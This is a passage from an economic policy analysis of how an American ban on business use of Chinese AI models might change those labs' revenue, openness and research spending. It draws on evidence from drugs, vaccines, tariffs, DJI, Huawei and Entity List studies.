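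A ban could lead Chinese labs either to keep giving their weights away or to start charging for them. Open weights are useful in countries where businesses don't trust Chinese servers or can't afford American models. Schaefer thinks Chinese models have more durable prospects in poorer countries than in the United States, and that their one real advantage is downloadable weights. If a rule stopped payments to Chinese labs but not downloads, the labs could keep American users only by offering free weights. But a startup that had lost paying customers could badly need to charge its remaining users, and the K3 licence suggests that Moonshot was already moving in that direction.

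Earlier American restrictions seem to have encouraged openness. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied how often developers copied open-source projects related to language models on the code-sharing site GitHub. Around major US policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The increase was clearest when the US government tightened chip controls. Jin and colleagues also describe Z.ai and Moonshot as having moved from partly open to more open strategies.

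This is only a loose guide to what a ban on American customers would do, because copying a project is free and other news at the time may have prompted some of the copying. Chip controls also favour openness because a lab without enough machines can let other companies run its models. That reason would weaken if a ban on American customers left a lab with spare machines.

Whether Chinese labs publish their weights would also affect training, because they save money by building on each other's published models. If a ban led them to release more weights in search of users elsewhere, it could speed up Chinese AI a little even as it reduced their income. If they kept their weights private instead, each lab would have to pay for more of its own research, and the weaker ones would fall behind sooner.

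## What happened in other industries when a market grew or closed

Nobody has measured how a lab's training changes when a country's businesses stop buying its models. Economists studying similar changes in other industries usually find that companies do more research when their market grows and less when it shrinks, but their estimates of the effect's size differ more than tenfold. Evidence from Chinese companies shut out of the United States is harder to use, because the most famous of them, Huawei, lost American suppliers as well as customers.

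### Why a larger market pays for more research

Inventing a drug, like training an AI model, costs the same however many people use it, so a project that would lose money in a small market can be profitable in a large one. Acemoglu and Linn (2004) based a model of drug research on this idea in *Market Size in Innovation*.

In the model, the company with the best drug of its kind earns a yearly profit π until a competitor invents a better one. Competitors together spend z a year on research, and each new drug costs them C on average. They increase their research until owning the best drug is worth exactly what it costs to invent. If r is the interest rate, their spending settles at

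z = π − rC

Suppose the best drug makes a profit of $100 million a year, a new one costs $200 million to invent, and the interest rate is 10%. Competitors then spend $80 million a year on research. If the market shrinks by 10%, the profit falls to $90 million and research spending falls by 12.5%, to $70 million.

Economists summarise such a response as an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in research ÷ percentage change in expected market

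The elasticity in the example is 1.25. It would be lower if each extra dollar of research produced less than the one before, or if a larger market attracted so many competitors that prices fell.

In the simplest version of the economic model, companies ignore markets that will open far in the future, because someone will have overtaken today's invention by then. AI models go out of date even faster than drugs; Moonshot, for example, replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro after three months. A lab deciding whether to train a particular model should therefore care mostly about American sales over the next year or so. Its shareholders have more reason to care about American sales in 2035, because they will also own part of its later models.

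### Estimates from drugs, vaccines and French exporters

Simply comparing sales with research would be misleading, because a good new product also enlarges its market. Researchers therefore look for market changes that the industry's own inventions didn't cause.

Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of the American population between 1970 and 2000 to estimate how market size affects the number of new drugs. They worked out which age groups used each category of drug, then calculated how the category's potential market changed as the baby boomers grew older. When a potential market grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs entering it rose by about 4%. Actual sales also grew by about 4% for each 1% of potential growth, so a 1% increase in actual sales corresponded to about 1% more new drugs.

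Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three American policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. In 1986 the government began to protect makers of certain childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination. Finkelstein compared the six diseases with others the policies didn't affect, and found that the number of new clinical trials for vaccines against the six rose 2.5-fold. Each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue led companies to invest about 6 cents more a year. But Finkelstein found no increase in patents or animal trials, the earlier stages of research, so companies seem to have tested more of the vaccines they already knew how to make.

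Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) report the lowest of the main estimates in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*. They used drug sales from 14 countries and counted drugs with new active ingredients. To isolate changes in demand, they used each country's income and deaths from each type of disease. Their preferred elasticity was 0.23, which implies that the industry needs about $2.5 billion of additional revenue to produce one more new drug. They suggest the response is small because competition reduces profit margins as a market grows, and because companies have already found the easiest drugs.

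*The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2022) followed French manufacturers from 1994 to 2012 and measured how demand changed in the foreign markets where each company already sold its products. A 1% change in export demand changed the number of new inventions patented by about 0.81%. Sales responded at once, but patents took two to five years. The whole effect on patents came from companies with above-average productivity, although less productive ones gained just as many sales.

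Much of the disagreement probably comes from researchers counting different things. Dubois and colleagues point out that companies can start many more trials without producing many more useful drugs. They cite another study in which a 1% larger market led to 2.8% more early-stage trials. If the number of finished AI models also responds little to market size, a lab that loses customers might cancel several experiments but still release its next model.

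### Applying the estimates to a lab

The table applies elasticities of 0.23 and 1 to a lab that loses American customers. As in the earlier calculations, the restriction costs the lab 40% of its American profit, net of what it earns from replacement customers. The American shares of future profit are assumptions, and shares of 5% to 30% match the rough range for the labs' current revenue.

| American share of expected profit | Fall in total expected profit | Fall in research at an elasticity of 0.23 | Fall in research at an elasticity of 1 |
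|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 15% | 6% | 1.4% | 6% |
| 30% | 12% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 50% | 20% | 4.6% | 20% |

A lab that spends $600 million a year on research and expects 15% of its profit from American businesses would cut its research by about $8 million to $36 million. If a restriction permanently reduced the lab's expected revenue by $100 million a year, Finkelstein's vaccine estimate of 6 cents per dollar would mean $6 million less research. That is probably too low for a Chinese startup like Z.ai, which spent more than twice its revenue on research in the first half of 2026. Spending that much makes sense only if it expects sales to grow enormously.

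These amounts shouldn't be added to the earlier estimates of lost income and investment, because they partly measure the same thing. Dubois and colleagues explain that the effect of cash from current sales is hard to separate from the effect of expected future sales. The elasticities may therefore include some of the funding effect as well as the return effect.

### Why AI may respond differently

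A drug company that expects fewer young patients can move its researchers to drugs for older people. Acemoglu and Linn would count this as less research in one category and more in another, even if the company's total budget stayed the same. Total research may therefore respond less to a change in market size than research in a single category does. An AI lab has less room to shift its spending this way, since the same general-purpose model serves users in the United States, Brazil and China.

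Patents also protect a new drug from copies for years, so its inventor collects much of what patients and insurers pay. A lab that publishes its weights under a permissive licence collects much less of what customers spend, so its market should be measured by the revenue it expects to receive.

The size of a training run also makes it harder to apply the drug industry's results to AI labs. A drug industry with hundreds of projects can drop a few of the least promising, so a 6% smaller market leads to slightly less research. A lab may have only one large training run planned. If a slightly weaker model would lose most of its customers to a competitor, the lab may keep the run at full size and cut something else. The elasticity of training spending to market size could then be close to zero for small losses and very large once a loss makes the whole run unprofitable.

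Acemoglu and Linn's economic model also allows for differences in how productive research is, which may matter more than the size of the market. If training a better AI model has become much easier, labs will train more even while they lose customers. A lab that is short of chips, or has a founder like DeepSeek's Liang, may hardly respond to the size of its market.

### Chinese exporters and American tariffs

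Tariffs are a better comparison than drugs in one respect: they made it harder for Chinese companies to sell to Americans without cutting off the companies' supplies. In *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges during the trade war that began in 2018. They calculated each company's exposure to the tariffs from the products it had exported before the war, so that its later decisions couldn't distort the measure. They compared 2018–2021 with 2014–2017, adjusting for China's own tariffs, American export controls and sanctions.

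For every 10 percentage points that American tariffs rose, an exposed company's patent applications fell by 10.88% and its research spending by 9.51%. The drop in patent applications grew over time and was larger at less productive companies.

The 9.51% cut in research is a strong response. Suppose a company sold 20% of its products to Americans and a 10-point tariff cut those sales by 15%. Its total sales would fall by 3%, so its research would have fallen by about 3% for each 1% of sales lost. If a lab reacted as strongly, a 6% fall in expected profit would reduce its research by about 19%. The tariff result is the best evidence from other industries for supporters of a ban.

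An ordinary exporter, however, probably depends more on profits to pay for research than a lab with billions of dollars from investors. Companies may also have cut research because they feared further tariffs, in which case lost sales alone had a smaller effect. The study compares exposed companies with less exposed ones, so it doesn't show how much research China lost overall, since an engineer who leaves an exporter may well join a company that sells only in China.

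Li, Liu and Yuan (2025), in *The Effect of the U.S.–China Trade War on Chinese Corporate Innovation*, also studied listed Chinese manufacturers but reached the opposite conclusion, that those facing higher American tariffs raised their research spending relative to others. They searched companies' annual reports for signs of competitive pressure, and think companies spent more on research to escape tougher competition. Exporters that lose American customers have to compete harder for those who remain, and a better product is one way to win them.

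The two studies disagree about similar companies in the same trade war, so it is uncertain whether tariffs raised or lowered research. Ma and colleagues' result seems more likely to apply to most exporters, because patents and spending both fell and the result agrees with the evidence from drugs and French exports. But Chinese labs are unusually close competitors. Moonshot and Z.ai sell similar models to similar customers, often through the same marketplace. If both lost their American customers, each might decide it needed a better model to take business from the other.

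*Trade Policy Uncertainty and Innovation* (Coelli, 2025) found that firms innovated more after trade policy became less uncertain, at least partly because of exports to the United States. The increase came later for high-quality inventions than for minor ones. These findings suggest that the threat of a ban could discourage research even if Washington never imposed one, though the effect on the most important work might take years to appear.

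### DJI and the direction of research

The drone maker DJI responded to a shrinking American market by changing what it developed. Ma and colleagues report that American tariffs on Chinese drones rose from 25% in 2018 to about 170% in 2025. DJI shifted research from hobby drones for American consumers to machines for farms and businesses in Asia, Latin America and Europe. It had emphasised sharp pictures and long-distance transmission, which suited film-makers and large open areas in the United States, but began to work more on fast response and a stable signal.

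DJI's sales of crop-spraying drones in China doubled in the first year after the tariff increase, and by the end of 2024 more than 400,000 of its farm drones were in use worldwide. DJI was not only losing customers. It has also been on the US Entity List since 2020, which restricts its access to American parts. But switching to farm drones would not have solved a parts shortage, so the change in products looks like a response to demand.

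Ma and colleagues found a similar change of direction among listed companies generally. Comparing the technical terms in Chinese and American patents, they found that a 10-point tariff increase made a company's patents 2.58% less similar to recent American ones. The gap was widest with the leading American innovators. In their model, the different tastes of American customers explain only about a fifth of this change, so there were probably other causes.

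A Chinese lab could make a comparable change without training less. It might put less effort into the coding tools that American software companies want and more into video, Chinese-language services or models that run on Huawei's chips. It could then fall behind in tests that Americans follow while spending as much as before. But labs would be unlikely to neglect coding, because it is useful almost everywhere and they use their own models to write software.

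### Huawei before and after 2019

Huawei, which makes phones and equipment for telephone networks, is the usual example of a Chinese company that American restrictions made stronger. The Commerce Department put it and 68 affiliates on the Entity List in 2019, so Google could no longer supply services for Huawei's new phones, which made them much less attractive outside China. Stricter rules in 2020 stopped the Taiwanese company TSMC and others from making the advanced chips that Huawei designed.

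The table's revenue figures for 2018 to 2021 and its research figure for 2021 come from Huawei's 2021 annual report. The first two research figures are estimates, because the company's 2019 report states only that research had taken more than 14% of revenue in recent years. The 2024 revenue comes from Fortune (2025), and the latest results come from Huawei (2026). The 2024 research figure is calculated from the 7% rise in 2025 that IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei FY2025* reported.

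| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Research spending (billion yuan) | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | about 100 | about 14% |
| 2019 | 859 | more than 120 | more than 14% |
| 2020 | 891 | less than 143 | less than 16% |
| 2021 | 637 | 143 | 22% |
| 2024 | 860 | about 180 | about 21% |
| 2025 | 881 | 192 | 22% |

Huawei's revenue grew by about 19% in both 2018 and 2019 but by only 3.8% in 2020, according to Fortune (2021). An analyst at the research firm Counterpoint warned that US restrictions could reduce the company's phone sales by $30 billion in 2021. Its total revenue fell by about $40 billion that year, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in late 2020.

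Huawei's research spending rose anyway. By 2025 it was almost twice the 2018 level, while revenue was only 22% higher. The company developed its own operating system, HarmonyOS, to replace Google's software, and had installed it on more than 220 million devices by the end of 2021. It returned to the market for expensive phones in 2023. It also developed the Ascend chips that Chinese labs now use in place of some of Nvidia's.

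Huawei could afford this because it held 357 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2020, enough to pay for two and a half years of research at the 2021 rate. Its employees own the company, so it had no outside shareholders demanding that it cut costs. DeepSeek, which has ample money and is controlled by its founder, resembles Huawei in these respects much more than MiniMax does.

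It is less clear that the restrictions made Huawei spend more than it otherwise would have. If its revenue had grown by 10% a year after 2018, about half the earlier rate, and research had stayed at 14% of revenue, it would have spent about 197 billion yuan on research in 2025, compared with the 192 billion it actually spent. The restrictions didn't stop Huawei's research, but they changed what it worked on. Whether they increased total spending depends on how quickly the company would have grown without them.

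American customers had little to do with this. North and South America together supplied only 52.5 billion yuan, or 6%, of Huawei's revenue in 2019, according to figures published by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. Converge Digest reported that sales in the Americas fell by 24.5% in 2020, while sales in China grew by 15.4%. Huawei's larger losses were among phone buyers in Europe and elsewhere, many of whom left because the company could no longer put Google's services or good chips in its phones.

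Huawei's sales growth in China eventually made up for its lost foreign sales. Between 2019 and 2025, its revenue outside China fell by about 88 billion yuan, while its revenue in China rose by about 110 billion. A large home market can therefore replace foreign customers, but this took Huawei six years, and a startup with one year's cash might not last that long.

### Studies of the Entity List

Studies of other companies on the Entity List give mixed results. In *Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues compared 182 listed companies with similar unlisted ones, drawn from a sample of about 28,000 Chinese companies that regularly filed patents. The number and quality of the listed companies' patents fell. The researchers judged quality partly by how often later patents cited a company's work.

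The decline came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, and companies with more patents at the start lost less. Cao and colleagues therefore attribute the damage mainly to the loss of American collaborators. A lab that employs few Americans and already has a strong research team might suffer less from being listed. Unlisted Chinese companies working in the same technologies also filed slightly fewer patents, so the Entity List may have damaged them too.

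Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, also found that export controls hurt innovation, at least in the short term. They studied companies on the Chinese stock market from 2010 to 2017 and traced the damage to lower-quality imports. Companies that relied heavily on imports suffered more, while those with more foreign business or stronger research coped better.

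Two studies found that Chinese companies did more research after the U.S. put them on its Entity List. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers 2017 to 2022, found that listed companies filed more patents and invested more in research, especially if they faced strong competition or high costs. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that research intensity, the share of revenue spent on research, rose by 16.58% in the year after listing. Government subsidies were one cause of the rise, which was largest at state-owned companies.

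Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in R&D spending or R&D intensity. They matched listed companies with similar unlisted ones and used data from 2015 to 2022, almost the same years as one of the studies that found an increase.

Research intensity, the share of revenue spent on research, can be a misleading measure of innovation because it can rise when a company loses sales. Huawei's rose from less than 16% to 22% in 2021, mostly because revenue fell. If revenue had stayed at its 2020 level, Huawei's 2021 research spending would have been only 16% of revenue.

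Washington also tends to list companies that are advancing quickly in important technologies, and many of them would have increased their research anyway. Matching reduces this problem but can't remove it, since officials may know about a promising project that doesn't appear in any accounts. Patent counts are an imperfect measure too, because a company can file several minor patents when subsidies reward it for doing so. Cao and colleagues' evidence of falling quality is therefore more informative than an increase in applications.

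### Lost customers and lost inputs

Opponents of American restrictions often argue that the restrictions only spur Chinese companies to innovate. Huawei's experience supports this argument, but mainly for restrictions on inputs. A company that can't buy a part needs a substitute before it can sell its product, so research on the substitute has an obvious return. Domestic suppliers benefit too, because they gain a large customer that can no longer buy the part from abroad.

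Cao and colleagues found some evidence that sanctions can spur innovation. Patents rose modestly among Chinese companies in fields that supply technology to sanctioned companies, but fell among companies that use the sanctioned companies' technology. So sanctions may spur suppliers more than the companies Washington targets. If chip controls spur anyone, Chinese chipmakers are the most likely to gain, and the labs have to train on worse or more expensive chips in the meantime.

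A lab that loses only customers has no missing supplies to replace. If Airbnb stopped using Qwen, Alibaba would still have the same chips, data and engineers, and no new invention would make Airbnb's use legal again. Alibaba might improve Qwen to attract customers in other countries, but it already had a reason to do that. A ban on American business use is therefore less likely than chip controls to encourage Chinese substitutes, and Huawei's example alone doesn't show that such a ban would backfire.

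An American ban could still lead to more research in other ways. Labs might compete harder for the remaining customers, as Li and colleagues think exporters did. The state might also give the labs more money, as it seems to have done for some companies on the Entity List, but these subsidies would have to exceed the lost revenue to speed up a lab's training.

The effect would depend on the restriction's legal form. A rule that only barred American businesses from using Kimi would take customers from Moonshot without affecting its supplies. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American technology and work with American engineers, which would give it more reason to develop or buy Chinese replacements. Listing could also do more damage, since losing American collaborators seems to have hurt listed companies most.
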